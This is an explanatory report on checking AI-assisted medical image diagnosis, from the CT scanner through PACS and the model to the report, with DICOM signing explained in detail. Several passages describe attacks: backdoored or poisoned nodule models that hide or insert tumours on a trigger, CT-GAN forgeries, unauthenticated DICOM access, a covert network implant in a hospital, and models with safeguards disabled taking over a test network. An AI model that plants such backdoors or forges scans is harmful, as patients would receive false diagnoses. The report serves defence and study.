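# Verifying the integrity of AI-based clinical diagnosis from image input to model output

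## Where an AI diagnosis can be corrupted between scanner and report

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to help read medical images, for example by marking suspicious spots on a mammogram or listing the nodules in a lung. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans, normally sees these findings next to the images and signs the final report. Between the scanner and the report, the images pass through several computers, often belonging to several companies, and a doctor who uses the AI's finding depends on all of them. Verifying the integrity of an AI diagnosis means checking that the image is a real, unaltered examination of this patient, that the approved model processed it, and that the result reached the record unchanged.

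The example throughout is a chest CT (computed tomography) scan, which combines X-rays taken at many angles into cross-sectional pictures of the body. A patient returns for a follow-up scan because an earlier one showed a small nodule, a spot in the lung that is usually harmless but occasionally an early cancer. The hospital runs a lung-nodule model on the new scan.

### Basic terms

DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) is the standard file format and network protocol for medical images. A DICOM file holds the pixels together with metadata on the patient, the device and the examination. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the format arranges files in a hierarchy, in which a patient has studies (examinations), a study has series (sets of related images) and a series has single images, with a unique identifier at each level. DICOM also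 defines the commands machines use to exchange files. C-STORE puts a file on a server, C-FIND searches the server, and C-GET and C-MOVE fetch files from it. The server is usually the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores a hospital's scans and sends them to viewers and AI software.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If any bit of the file changes, the hash changes. A hash alone does not prevent tampering, because someone who can replace the file can often replace the stored hash too. A digital signature guards against this because the signer creates it from the hash using a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. DICOM has its own mechanism for signing images.

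A trained model is a file of numbers, often many millions of them, with code that applies them to an input. Developers show the model example scans on which doctors have marked the nodules, and adjust the numbers step by step until the output matches the marks. Then they freeze the numbers. Running the frozen model on a new scan is called inference. Nobody can tell how a model will behave just by reading its numbers, so someone who inspects a tampered file may notice nothing wrong.

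### From the scanner to the report

The chain starts when the technologist operating the scanner picks a patient from a worklist sent by the hospital's ordering system. The scanner workstation receives X-ray measurements from the detector, reconstructs them into slices, writes the chosen patient's details into each file and sends the series to the PACS. On some scanners, AI has already affected the pixel values by this point. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes deep-learning reconstruction engines that run inside the scanner and send their output to the PACS as standard DICOM series.

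The PACS receives the series, stores it and sends copies onward. The trigger for sending a copy to the AI software varies. In the hospital network of *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting*, the PACS forwards a study to a cloud server once the technologist completes it. In *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), software inside the hospital pulls studies from the PACS when a physician asks for them or on a schedule, and neither the images nor the model leaves the building. The hospital must trust an additional outside company under the cloud design, while the local design leaves its own staff to protect the machine that runs the model.

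Next, software decides which model, if any, should run on which series. PACS-AI does this with rules that can depend on the metadata, so a wrong label can send the chest CT to the wrong model, or to none, even if the image itself is unaltered. Conversion software then turns the DICOM files into the form the model accepts. Typically it sorts the slices into order, rescales the stored values to the CT density scale, resamples the volume to a fixed spacing and drops most of the metadata. The resulting block of numbers no longer carries the patient's name, so until the result comes back, only the software's records link it to the patient.

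The inference server receives the block and loads the model. A common type of nodule detector uses one network to outline the lungs and a second to search inside the outline. The server then sends a list of candidate nodules, usually with a position, size and score for each.

Software then packs this list into a result object. It may be a DICOM structured report, which holds measurements and codes instead of pixels, or a DICOM segmentation, which marks the pixels that belong to the nodule. *MAIA* (2025), which describes a platform for medical AI, gives the example of a model that outlines brain metastases and returns its predictions to the hospital's PACS as a segmentation file. Hospitals cannot assume that all results will use the same format. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) published a common set of rules in *AI Results (AIR)* (2022), but issued it for trial implementation.

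At the last stage, the result can travel by two separate routes. In the cloud-based system, image overlays go back to the PACS, where the radiologist reviews them for quality. The structured report goes through a message router to the reporting software, and a dictation macro inserts its contents into the radiologist's text. Corruption of a number in the report may therefore not show in the overlay the radiologist checks, or vice versa.

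### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Integrity means that nobody has changed the data or software without authorisation since a stated moment. It fails, for example, if someone opens the stored chest CT and erases a nodule. A signature that the PACS adds on arrival covers only changes made after that moment, so it cannot detect changes made between the scanner and the PACS.

Authenticity means that the image comes from the device, patient and examination named in its metadata. If a technologist selects the wrong patient on the worklist, the hashes still match because the scan hasn't changed since the scanner wrote it, but a nodule in the image is attributed to the wrong person.

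An approved model can run on the correct, unaltered scan and still miss a nodule. Digital signatures can't detect that mistake, so the model's accuracy has to be evaluated medically.

Robustness means that the answer survives small changes to the input that ought not to matter. A model lacks it if the nodule disappears from its output after a shift in pixel values too slight for a radiologist to see. (Researchers call an input that someone has altered in this way on purpose an adversarial example.)

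### Seven questions about one scan

For the chest CT, these properties turn into seven questions that a hospital would have to answer before it could vouch for the result.

1. Is the image from this device and this patient? A mix-up at the worklist is enough to make the answer no.
2. Is the image unaltered? Someone may have edited the pixels, or only the date in the metadata, which would spoil a comparison with the earlier scan.
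3. Did the model receive a faithful and suitable version? Conversion software could stack the slices in the wrong order, or the router could send a scan of the abdomen.
4. Is the model the approved one, and free of planted behaviour? The server could hold last year's version. It could also hold the right version with a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input.
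5. Did that model run on that image? A faulty server could return the previous patient's result, and a dishonest operator could run a cheaper model than the one the hospital pays for.
6. Would a small change to the image alter the answer?
7. Did the result arrive unchanged? A measurement of 4 mm that becomes 14 mm in the report can change the patient's treatment.

The questions call for different kinds of check. A hash can show whether a file has changed if the hospital holds a trustworthy reference value. The hospital needs testing and judgement, not a hash, to determine whether a scan suits a model or whether a developer planted something before computing the hash. Answering one question also does very little to answer the others. For example, a hospital can fully verify its model and still get a wrong diagnosis because the scan was forged.

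### Who could interfere, and what they can reach

An outsider who can reach a DICOM server over the network may not need an account to use it. Yaben and colleagues point out that the standard makes user identification optional and lets servers ignore it. They installed four PACS servers and two viewers from five vendors, and none of the six products enforced authentication for DICOM connections. On a server without access control, an outsider can use C-STORE to add falsified images to a patient's file. The same weakness helps anyone who has got past the hospital's firewall another way, such as with a stolen password.

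Insiders can corrupt a diagnosis even when the connections between machines are encrypted. A technologist can choose what goes into the metadata, and an administrator can change files in the PACS or swap the model on the server. In *Medical Image Integrity Issues*, Clunie, who edits the DICOM standard, attributes many attacks to insiders and lists them as "incompetent, compromised, malicious", of which only the last implies bad intent.

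Suppliers have access to the model, the conversion software and, in cloud designs, the server, which are the parts a hospital can least easily inspect. Renato Cuocolo, a radiologist at the University of Salerno, described the worst case in a talk at the European Congress of Radiology that AuntMinnieEurope reported in *ECR*. An attacker adds poisoned samples to the training data, and the model works normally until a particular scanner tag or noise pattern triggers it to insert or hide a tumour. In Cuocolo's view, the developer has to retrain such a model because it cannot be patched.

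A supplier can also do harm unknowingly. Cleveland Clinic researchers, whose paper Health Imaging summarised in *Imaging AI adds value to patient data*, warned that each AI product adds a source of DICOM files outside the radiology practice's direct control, and that such a source could push manipulated files into an otherwise secure PACS. They were concerned about the preamble, a section at the start of every DICOM file, but said nobody had yet publicly disclosed an attack through it.

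People tend to forget that the patient can be an adversary. Someone who wants an insurance payment or a disability pension has a motive to fake a disease. Such a patient controls very little of the chain, but can lie about their identity at the desk, send a sick relative in their place, or bring in a disc of scans from another clinic. CT-GAN, a research program that adds tumours to CT scans or removes them, suggests that forging the scans on the disc no longer requires the skill it once did. Cuocolo expects realistic fake evidence in hospital archives to lead to legal disputes over fraud.

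As a last line of defence against all of this, he proposes that the radiologist look at the raw pixels and not only at the AI overlay. That works if someone has corrupted the AI server's copy or the result, because the original in the PACS will not match. If the forgery was already in the PACS, the radiologist sees the same forged scan that the model analysed.

Corruption often involves no adversary. Cuocolo gives the example of software that removes a small lesion while cleaning noise out of an image. The patient is harmed just as if someone had erased the lesion deliberately, but accidental and malicious changes need different defences. A plain hash catches a file damaged by a failing disk, but a malicious editor might recompute the hash to match the altered file, and only a signature with a well-guarded key will expose that. A signature doesn't help when a worklist error attaches the wrong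 patient's name to a scan, because the scanner would sign the wrong name too.

Practitioners also disagree here about how much checking is worthwhile. Clunie says hospitals usually consider reliable transport and storage sufficient, and he calls hashes and signatures "unusual, unnecessary, expensive". He is probably right about accidents in transit. The argument for more checking is that someone might deliberately tamper with the images, so its strength depends on how easily an attacker could reach them.

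### Imaging servers on the open internet

In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, a survey by the research arm of the security company TrendAI, Huq and Alves counted 3,627 DICOM servers in more than 100 countries that anyone on the internet could reach. They used data that the search engine Shodan collected in November and December 2025. Only five of the servers (0.14%) were on the port that DICOM designates for TLS, the encryption that also protects web traffic. 99.56% accepted a connection that used a default application title, the name DICOM programs use to identify one another.

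These figures come from TrendAI, which sells security products and describes them at the end of the article. Huq and Alves did not investigate the servers directly, so the survey cannot show what any one server would have returned. They also acknowledge that TLS can run on other ports. Most importantly, the survey does not count hospitals that keep their PACS behind a firewall, so the percentages describe exposed servers, not hospitals in general. Huq and Alves could identify 334 organisations behind the servers, of which 231 were in healthcare.

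The figure on application titles is weaker evidence than it looks. Yaben and colleagues explain that the titles are used for routing, sent in plain text and easy to fake, so a server would gain little by checking them. The default in question, ANY-SCP, also goes in the field for the server's own title. A server that accepts it is accepting a connection request addressed to a name that may not be its own, which is not quite the "no caller validation" that Huq and Alves infer.

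In January 2026, Yaben and colleagues also ran a scan that amounts to an independent check, covering the whole IPv4 address space on five common DICOM ports. Their probe only opened a connection and requested an echo. At first, 6,646 addresses seemed to offer DICOM. The team removed 2,625 (39%) as decoys and other noise, and 42 more refused the connection. The remaining 3,979 systems all accepted commands without a login, and none used encryption.

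The total is close to TrendAI's, which is reassuring, though the agreement may be partly luck. Yaben and colleagues treated a reply without the software identifier that the standard requires as one sign of a decoy. Huq and Alves filtered for decoys by other means, but kept 1,175 servers that gave no such identifier, about a third of their total. Some of those may not be medical systems.

It is unclear how many of the exposed systems belong to hospitals. Yaben and colleagues could tie only five addresses to hospitals and several to clinics, using an ownership database they admit is incomplete. An earlier scan by Yazdanmehr found over 16 million personal records on a similar number of exposed servers, so Yaben and colleagues reject the idea that the rest are test machines.

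To see whether anyone exploits this access, the same team ran two decoy servers stocked with fake patients for 324 days and recorded 15 attempts to retrieve the whole patient list. Twelve came from a single address at an academic institution that says its network scanning is not malicious. The attempts are evidence of snooping, but the team reports no attempt to plant or replace a medical scan. This is only weak evidence that such tampering does not happen, since the decoys were easy to recognise and a capable attacker may have left.

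Hospitals can no longer assume, as security planning long has, that turning one foothold into control of a network takes a skilled human. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), two OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled took over a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The network had no human defenders, and a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026), so the result does not show that AI can defeat a hospital with a capable security team.

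## Forged scans and how well they deceive radiologists and diagnostic models

### Generated, edited and swapped images

Someone can forge a chest CT in several ways to get a false diagnosis. Software can generate an entire scan of a body that doesn't exist, or edit a small part of a real scan to add or erase a nodule. The crudest method, which needs no image software, is to file a genuine scan of one person in another person's record.

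These forgeries leave different traces. A wholly generated scan has to be realistic in every detail, from the shape of the ribs to the grain of the image noise, and its anatomy won't match the patient's earlier scans. A local edit keeps the patient's own anatomy, so comparing it with an earlier scan can reveal the forgery only at the spot that changed. A swapped scan is a real scan of someone else, so searching it for generated pixels won't reveal the forgery.

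Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that radiologists can catch a completely replaced image because they also see the patient's history and earlier examinations. The researchers therefore regard edits to the lesion itself as the harder test. The same argument should apply to a swapped scan if the patient has earlier images and somebody opens them. But their readers saw only images, without any history, so the study did not measure how often this safeguard works.

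### Filling a hole in a CT scan

The best-known demonstration of a local edit is CT-GAN, which Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built to add lung cancer to CT scans or remove it. They wrote in *CT-GAN* that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet shown how to alter a 3D medical image both realistically and automatically. CT-GAN is named after the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One network, the generator, produces images. The other learns to distinguish them from real ones, and its classifications are used to improve the generator.

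A lung scan can contain more than 157 million voxels (the 3D equivalent of pixels), far more than a GAN of the time could produce. CT-GAN therefore works on a small cube cut out of the scan. It blanks the centre of the cube, and a generator fills the hole to match the tissue around it. The program adds cancer with a generator trained on nodules at least 10 mm across and removes it with one trained on harmless spots under 3 mm. It then adds noise to hide the blur from processing and pastes the cube back into the scan.

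Nearly all of a scan forged this way is the patient's real scan, with correct metadata, so checking that the body belongs to the patient does not detect the forgery. The method also needs no human editor, so malware could carry it out inside a hospital network with no internet connection, in the short time between the scan and the radiologist's reading.

Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether an attacker would need a neural network. They wrote a simpler program that pasted real nodules from other patients' scans into healthy lungs. One radiologist examined ten of these forgeries mixed with ten genuine scans and labelled all ten forgeries and three of the genuine scans as fake. The pasted nodules had cut through airways, and their noise did not match the surroundings. The paper contrasts this with CT-GAN, which it says succeeds nearly every time, but the two results aren't directly comparable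 because this radiologist knew to look for forgeries and the readers behind CT-GAN's near-perfect rate did not.

### The hospital test

To use a forged scan, an attacker has to get it into the diagnostic chain. Mirsky and colleagues tested how hard this is by trying to break into a hospital's radiology department, with the hospital's permission. They waited at night until cleaners opened the doors, then hid a small computer on the cable between the CT scanner's workstation and the PACS network. Installing it took 30 seconds, and afterwards they could reach it wirelessly from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

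The team then scanned a medical dummy and monitored the traffic on the cable. The scanner sent one copy of the images unencrypted to an internal web viewer and another to the PACS over TLS. To their surprise, the researchers could read the second copy too. Within ten minutes they had also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff. The supplier of the PACS software, which had over 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice".

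The researchers tested only one hospital, at least seven years ago, so the result is weak evidence of how many others would have stopped the intruders. They also did not carry out a full attack, since they intercepted images of a dummy and no doctor diagnosed a patient from a forged scan. They showed in one experiment that an attacker could reach the scans, and in another that forged scans deceive radiologists.

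### How three radiologists and a model read CT-GAN's forgeries

Mirsky and colleagues hired three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience. In a blind trial, each diagnosed 80 complete chest CTs without knowing that the researchers had tampered with any. CT-GAN had added nodules to 30 of the scans and removed every nodule from another 30. The remaining 20 were genuine, half of them with cancer. The researchers also ran the scans through a lung-cancer model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017.

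On genuine scans, the radiologists together missed cancer once in 30 readings (a reading is one radiologist examining one scan) and never reported a cancer that was not there. The forgeries deceived them almost every time, according to totals summed from the paper's counts.

| Forgery | Unit counted | Radiologists deceived | Model deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules added | Scan | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
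| Nodules added | Nodule | 98 of 102 | 34 of 34 |
| Nodules removed | Scan | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |
| Nodules removed | Nodule | 174 of 183 | 57 of 61 |

The three radiologists' consensus was that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or biopsy and that all needed follow-up. Only one radiologist reported anything odd, which was some noise near a single removed nodule.

The paper gives different rates for how often forged scans deceived their readers. The introduction gives 99% for added cancer and 94% for removed cancer, while the results section gives 99.2% and 95.8% and describes the model as completely fooled. Both pairs make sense if the introduction covers only the radiologists and the results section adds the model as a fourth reader that misread every forged scan. But the paper's table contradicts that explanation, since the model still reported cancer in 4 of the 30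 scans from which CT-GAN had removed it. The table also shows the radiologists being fooled by slightly fewer removals than the text does. The paper does not explain these discrepancies, and the table's counts are safer to use.

The radiologists then took part in an open trial of 20 scans, five of each type, in which they knew about the attack and had to say which nodules were real, fake or removed. According to the paper's introduction, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added cancer and 87% of those with removed cancer, while the results section gives 70% and 90%. The same explanation fits, since the radiologists' 9 and 13 errors out of 15 readings become 14 and 18 out of 20 if the model's five readings are added to each group and the model failed on every scan. Either way, the warning helped with added nodules and did very little for removed ones. This is expected, because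 radiologists can inspect a fake nodule, but a removed one leaves ordinary-looking lung.

When results are counted by location, the three radiologists recognised 2 of 30 removals and wrongly marked 5 of 23 untouched places as removals. But one of them learned to recognise a pattern that revealed several forgeries, which Mirsky and colleagues take as a sign that training could help.

The open trial used only five scans of each type, too few to estimate precisely how often the forgeries deceive radiologists. The panel of three radiologists was also small, but Mirsky and colleagues argue that more readers would probably not change the outcome because the three agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). This agreement means that the forgeries worked on all three, but they might not work equally well on a chest specialist with 20 years of experience.

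### X-rays from a chatbot

Building CT-GAN took some expertise, but by 2025 anyone could ask ChatGPT for an X-ray. In March 2026, Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and his colleagues published a test of such images in *Radiology*, the journal of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). According to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them entirely AI-generated.

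The study had three phases. In the first, radiologists who did not know the study's purpose rated the quality of 154 X-rays of various body parts and diagnosed each one. GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, had made 77 of these images. In the second, the researchers told the radiologists that some of the images were synthetic and asked them to identify which. In the third, the radiologists did the same for 110 chest X-rays, half of them from RoentGen, an open-source generator built at Stanford.

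The most widely reported figure from this study is 41%. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, this is the share of radiologists (seven of 17) who noticed without prompting that the set contained AI-generated X-rays. It doesn't measure how many fakes any of them could have identified. Two news reports misdescribed it: MedBound Times' *AI-Generated X-Rays Fool Radiologists and Chatbots* presented it as how often radiologists correctly identified fake images, and JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* as the share who recognised that the images were of poor technical quality. The radiologists were also not entirely unprompted. *AI-generated x-rays now fool radiologists* explains that the researchers asked at the end of the questionnaire whether anything had seemed unusual, which radiologists aren't asked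 at work.

Once the radiologists knew some images were fake, they correctly distinguished real and fake images in the GPT-4o set an average of 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. The average on the RoentGen set was 70%. Experience, which ranged from 0 to 40 years, made no measurable difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better than the others.

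The researchers gave the same task to four vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) reports accuracies on the GPT-4o set of 85.1% for GPT-4o, 82.5% for GPT-5, 59.1% for Llama 4 Maverick and 56.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two OpenAI models did best on images that an OpenAI model had made. On RoentGen's images, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 75.5%. A hospital will not know which generator a forger used, so the lower figure is more relevant.

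The researchers removed images with obvious flaws before showing them to anyone. This made the fakes harder to catch than a random sample would be, though a competent forger would do the same. The tests took place between April and August 2025, and image generators have improved since.

### Newer generators and a larger panel

In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (July 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues used two more recent models from OpenAI and Google to make chest X-rays, each showing one of four diseases. Four radiologists judged 1,280 synthetic images and 320 real ones. They caught the synthetic images in 45.0% of readings and wrongly flagged the real ones in 7.6%.

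Radiologists caught 56.1% of the fakes when the model worked from a written description alone, but only 34.0% when it also had a real, normal X-ray to start from. The second method adds disease to a real person's anatomy, so it is closer to CT-GAN's edits than to inventing a body from scratch. A patient with a normal X-ray of their own could use it to seek a disability pension fraudulently. Wang and colleagues raise that possibility but did not study actual fraud.

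The radiologists did much better when they could compare a fake with a real X-ray. Wang and colleagues took fakes that a radiologist had missed and showed each one to the same radiologist again, next to a real X-ray showing the same disease. The radiologists then picked out the fake 79.1% of the time when it came from the OpenAI model and 84.4% of the time when it came from the Google model, compared with 50% for guessing. A radiologist on duty rarely has a matching real image to compare with a suspect one.

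The 7.6% false-alarm rate matters as much as the misses. In a set of 10,000 X-rays with one forgery, radiologists who performed as they did in this experiment would flag about 760 genuine X-rays and more likely than not miss the forged one. They would probably flag fewer in practice, because four out of five images in the experiment were synthetic, which may well have made them suspicious. Wang and colleagues warn against treating their results as real-world screening performance. The images were also cropped, square copies instead of the DICOM files that radiologists normally view.

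Small panels are a weakness of all these studies, so Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh tested 182 radiologists. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*, the panel identified 75.0% of synthetic images and 83.4% of real ones, and again experience made no difference. However, the test used only 20 synthetic and 10 real images. Accuracy was lowest for CT images (70%, against 91% for X-rays), and only 24% of the radiologists identified the most convincing fake, a CT of the head. With so few images, a few unusually good or bad fakes could account for the gap between CT and X-ray. AuntMinnie calls the differences between scan types not significant but gives a p-value of 0.015, which researchers would usually count as significant, and does not explain the discrepancy.

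Readers did worse in an earlier experiment with wholly generated body CT images. In *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis*, ten readers recognised synthetic images in 51.9% of 1,500 readings, which is no better than chance.

Across the studies, detection rates for readers who were warned about fakes ranged from about a third to three quarters, depending on the generator, the type of image and the readers. The more robust finding is that years of experience reading scans do not seem to make radiologists better at spotting fakes, perhaps because their training has never rewarded that skill.

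### Why a better diagnostic model does not help

The diagnostic model's task is to find nodules in the pixels, and CT-GAN's forged scans do contain them, so it is slightly misleading to say the model is "fooled". A more accurate model would, if anything, find a forged nodule more reliably.

The mammogram study from 2021 illustrates this. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to separate mammograms with cancer from those without, then used GANs to insert cancerous tissue into normal images and remove it from cancerous ones. Of 363 images that the model had classified correctly, the forged version reversed the answer in 251 (69.1%). Removal worked in 42 of 44 cases and insertion in 209 of 319. The researchers also measured how well the model separated the two classes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.82 on the genuine images. On the forgeries it scored 0.94, with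 the forger's intended answer counted as correct. In other words, the model agreed with the forger more than it agreed with the truth about real patients. (It was not a strong model to begin with, and missed 30 of 74 genuine cancers.)

Five breast radiologists who looked for forged mammograms caught between 29% and 71% of them. Zhou and colleagues then trained them on 100 pairs of real and forged images, after which two of the five were worse at recognising genuine mammograms. Teaching people that fakes exist can make them trust real images less, which leads to repeated scans and delayed diagnoses.

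If a radiologist treats the AI as a second opinion and it marks the same nodule the radiologist has just seen, the agreement feels like confirmation even if the scan is forged.

### What earlier scans and clinical notes would add

In the experiments by Mirsky, Zhou and Wang, readers judged scans without the patient's earlier images. Hospital radiologists often have those images, which is probably the main reason to think the published rates overstate the danger.

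For the patient with the follow-up CT, the effect would depend on the forgery. If an attacker had erased the nodule, the radiologist would notice it was missing when comparing the new scan with the old one. That would be a reason to look more closely, but some nodules disappear by themselves, and the radiologist might simply report that this one had resolved. If the attacker had added a large new nodule, the earlier scan would show clean lung in that place, as it would if a real cancer had grown quickly. A biopsy or another scan would then have a good chance of exposing the forgery, but only after a few frightening and possibly harmful weeks for the patient. An attacker who still had access could also tamper with the next scan. Mirsky and colleagues say they found a way to make a forged nodule grow over time, though they left it out of the version they tested.

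Comparison with earlier scans is also impossible for a patient who has none, and an attacker who controls the PACS can alter old files along with new ones. Rajesh Bhayana and Satheesh Krishna of the University of Toronto concluded in an editorial on the *Radiology* study, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Can you spot a 'deepfake' x-ray?*, that visual inspection alone may no longer be enough to authenticate an image. The results support their conclusion, at least for images without a trustworthy history.

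### Evidence of real incidents

All the forgeries described so far came from researchers. Mirsky and colleagues list many possible motives, including insurance fraud, research sabotage, ransom and murder, but cite no case of anyone altering a real patient's scan. Tordjman likewise discusses hypothetical attacks by hackers. Yaben and colleagues saw no attempt to plant or replace a scan on their decoy servers.

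Tampering may go undetected because a good forgery looks like an ordinary scan. If a forgery leads to a wrong diagnosis, the hospital will most likely blame the radiologist, the model or bad luck, particularly if it kept no trustworthy copy of the original for comparison. Because the frequency of malicious alteration in clinical care is currently unknown, hospitals have to decide how much to spend on prevention based on how easy the attack is and how much harm it could do.

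## Signing images at the scanner and recording their history

Radiologists and diagnostic models can't reliably recognise a good forgery from its pixels, so a hospital needs evidence created before anyone could tamper with the image, and the scanner is the natural place to create it. Mirsky and colleagues, who built CT-GAN, concluded that the best way to detect such tampering is to have the scanner digitally sign every scan. The DICOM standard already defines how to sign images, though few hospitals seem to do it.

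### How a scanner signs a slice

A chest CT usually leaves the scanner as several hundred DICOM files, one per slice, and each file needs its own signature. A file is a long list of attributes, such as the patient's name, the slice thickness and the pixels. Every attribute has a numeric tag, a data type and a value. DICOM (2025) reprints the signing procedure in a proposal to modernise its wording. For one slice, it works like this:

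1. The scanner's software picks the attributes to sign and writes a list of their tags into the file.
2. It puts those attributes end to end in a stated encoding, adds details of the signature itself (including the date and time) and computes a hash of the resulting bytes.
3. It signs the hash with the scanner's private key.
4. It attaches a certificate, which links the public key to a named device or manufacturer. It can also attach a timestamp from an outside service.
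5. The PACS, or any other receiver, computes the hash again from the file it received and uses the public key to check the signature against it.

DICOM's current profiles use the RSA algorithm for the signature. The private key is a number *d*, and the public key is a pair of numbers, *n* and *e*. The software pads the hash to make a large number *m* and computes the signature *s*:

*s* = *m*^*d* mod *n*

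Here "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The receiver computes *s*^*e* mod *n*, which equals *m* if the signature is genuine, and compares the result with the hash it computed itself. Nobody knows a practical way to work out *d* from *n* and *e* when *n* is long enough, so only someone with the private key could have produced *s*.

The date and time in step 2 come from the signer's own clock and, according to the DICOM standard, are not completely verifiable. To get a certified timestamp, the software sends the signature to a third party, which returns a signed statement of when it received the signature. If the scanner's certificate later expires or someone copies its key, the timestamp shows that the signature existed before then.

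An attacker could add a nodule to a scan, sign the altered slice with their own key and attach a matching certificate. The signature would pass verification, so the receiver also has to check that the certificate belongs to a scanner the hospital recognises. Mirsky and colleagues advise administrators to confirm that the certificates are valid and that the radiologists' viewing software verifies the signatures.

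Deleting the signature would be even easier for an attacker. DICOM doesn't require scanners to sign, so an unsigned slice looks normal. The hospital can close this gap only by requiring its PACS to flag any unsigned image from a scanner that is supposed to sign.

If each slice is signed separately, someone can delete the three slices that show a small nodule and the signatures on all the others will still be valid. DICOM allows a separate document to list an examination's files with their signatures or hashes. Comparing the files with a signed list would reveal that slices were missing.

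Some parts of the file can't be signed. The exclusions, listed in Innolitics's browsable copy of the standard, include attributes of unknown type and everything with a group number below 0008, a range that includes the file's technical header. The signature also leaves out the preamble that worried the Cleveland Clinic researchers, because it comes before the attributes. DICOM has a separate hash that covers a whole stored file, including the preamble.

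### What the three profiles protect

A DICOM signature profile sets rules for who signs, which algorithms they use, and which attributes the signature covers. The Base profile in DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) prescribes RSA, a choice of hash functions and the certificate format, but does not specify which attributes to sign. The Creator and Authorization profiles build on it and list attributes that every signature must cover.

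The Creator profile is meant for the machine that makes the image. The list of what its signature must cover, in DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2024), has 30 entries, many of them for other kinds of image. For a chest CT, the signature must cover the pixels, the equipment details and the unique identifiers of the image, series and study. The list omits the patient's name, hospital number and date of birth, which DICOM groups together as the Patient Module, so signing them is optional. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, by Zhang, Ge and colleagues (March 2026), proposes new versions of the profiles for DICOM's security working group, and its Creator list also omits the Patient Module.

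This omission matters for the simplest forgery, a genuine scan filed under the wrong name. Suppose someone with access to the PACS puts a healthy person's name on a cancer patient's chest CT. A Creator signature on the minimum list is still valid, because the scanner made these pixels and nobody has changed them. The hospital might still catch the swap through the study identifier, which the signature covers. The ordering system normally issues that identifier with the order, so looking it up would lead back to the original patient. However, checking the signature doesn't include this lookup, so someone has to do it separately.

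A manufacturer could make later relabelling detectable by adding the patient's details to the signed attributes. Any change to those details would then invalidate the signature, but a mistake at the worklist would still go undetected.

The Authorization profile is for the technician or physician who approves the image. DICOM requires the signature to cover any value this person could verify, such as a patient name displayed by the software. The software identifies the signer through a login or smart card, so the hospital also knows who approved the scan under that patient's name. This is better evidence of the patient's identity than a Creator signature, but a technician who chose the wrong line on the worklist may well approve the result without noticing.

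A less obvious gap in the Creator list is that it doesn't name the Image Plane or CT Image modules. In an ordinary one-slice-per-file CT, these hold the spacing between pixels, the position of the slice and the numbers that convert stored values to the CT density scale. Doubling the pixel spacing can make an AI measure a 4 mm nodule as 8 mm, even though every pixel is intact. DICOM applies the requirement to attributes wherever they appear, not to modules as such, so a manufacturer might read some of these values as covered by another entry. A hospital buying a scanner should ask for the exact list of attributes the scanner signs.

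### Four changes to the chest CT

Suppose the scanner has signed each slice of the follow-up CT under the Creator profile, using only the minimum list. The technologist, who could see the patient's name on the console, has added an Authorization signature. Four things might then happen to a slice.

| Change | Creator signature | Authorization signature |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits one voxel | Breaks | Breaks |
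| A clerk corrects the patient's name | Holds | Breaks |
| The PACS recompresses the slice without loss | Holds if the scanner hashed uncompressed pixels | Same |
| The PACS recompresses the slice with loss | Breaks | Breaks |

Editing a voxel changes the bytes that go into the hash, so both signatures on that slice fail, while those on neighbouring slices still pass. A forged nodule normally spans several slices, all of which would fail. A failed signature doesn't show where in the slice the change is or whether it matters medically, which is one reason researchers also study watermarks.

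The more attributes a signature covers, the more legitimate corrections will invalidate it. For example, hospitals change patients' names to fix a spelling mistake, record a marriage or identify an unconscious patient whom staff registered as unknown. The Creator signature stays valid after such a change because it does not cover the name. The Authorization signature becomes invalid even though the record is now more accurate, so someone has to approve and sign the slice again. If this happens often, staff will learn to ignore invalid signatures.

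Lossless compression makes the file smaller without changing any pixel value. A DICOM file records which encoding the signer used for the hash, which may differ from the encoding used to send the file. If the scanner hashed uncompressed pixels, the receiver can decompress the slice to recover the same bytes and get the same hash. If the scanner hashed compressed data, a different compression method will produce different bytes and the signature will fail. According to the DICOM standard, even splitting the same compressed data into different fragments can invalidate the signature.

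Lossy compression discards detail to save more space, so the pixel values themselves change. No choice of encoding can rescue the signature. The software should also record in the file that it used lossy compression, and that record is among the attributes the Creator signature covers. The receiver learns that the slice differs from the one the scanner made, but can't tell from the signature whether the difference is harmless compression or an erased nodule. (Whether the compression harms the nodule model is a separate matter, which needs testing.)

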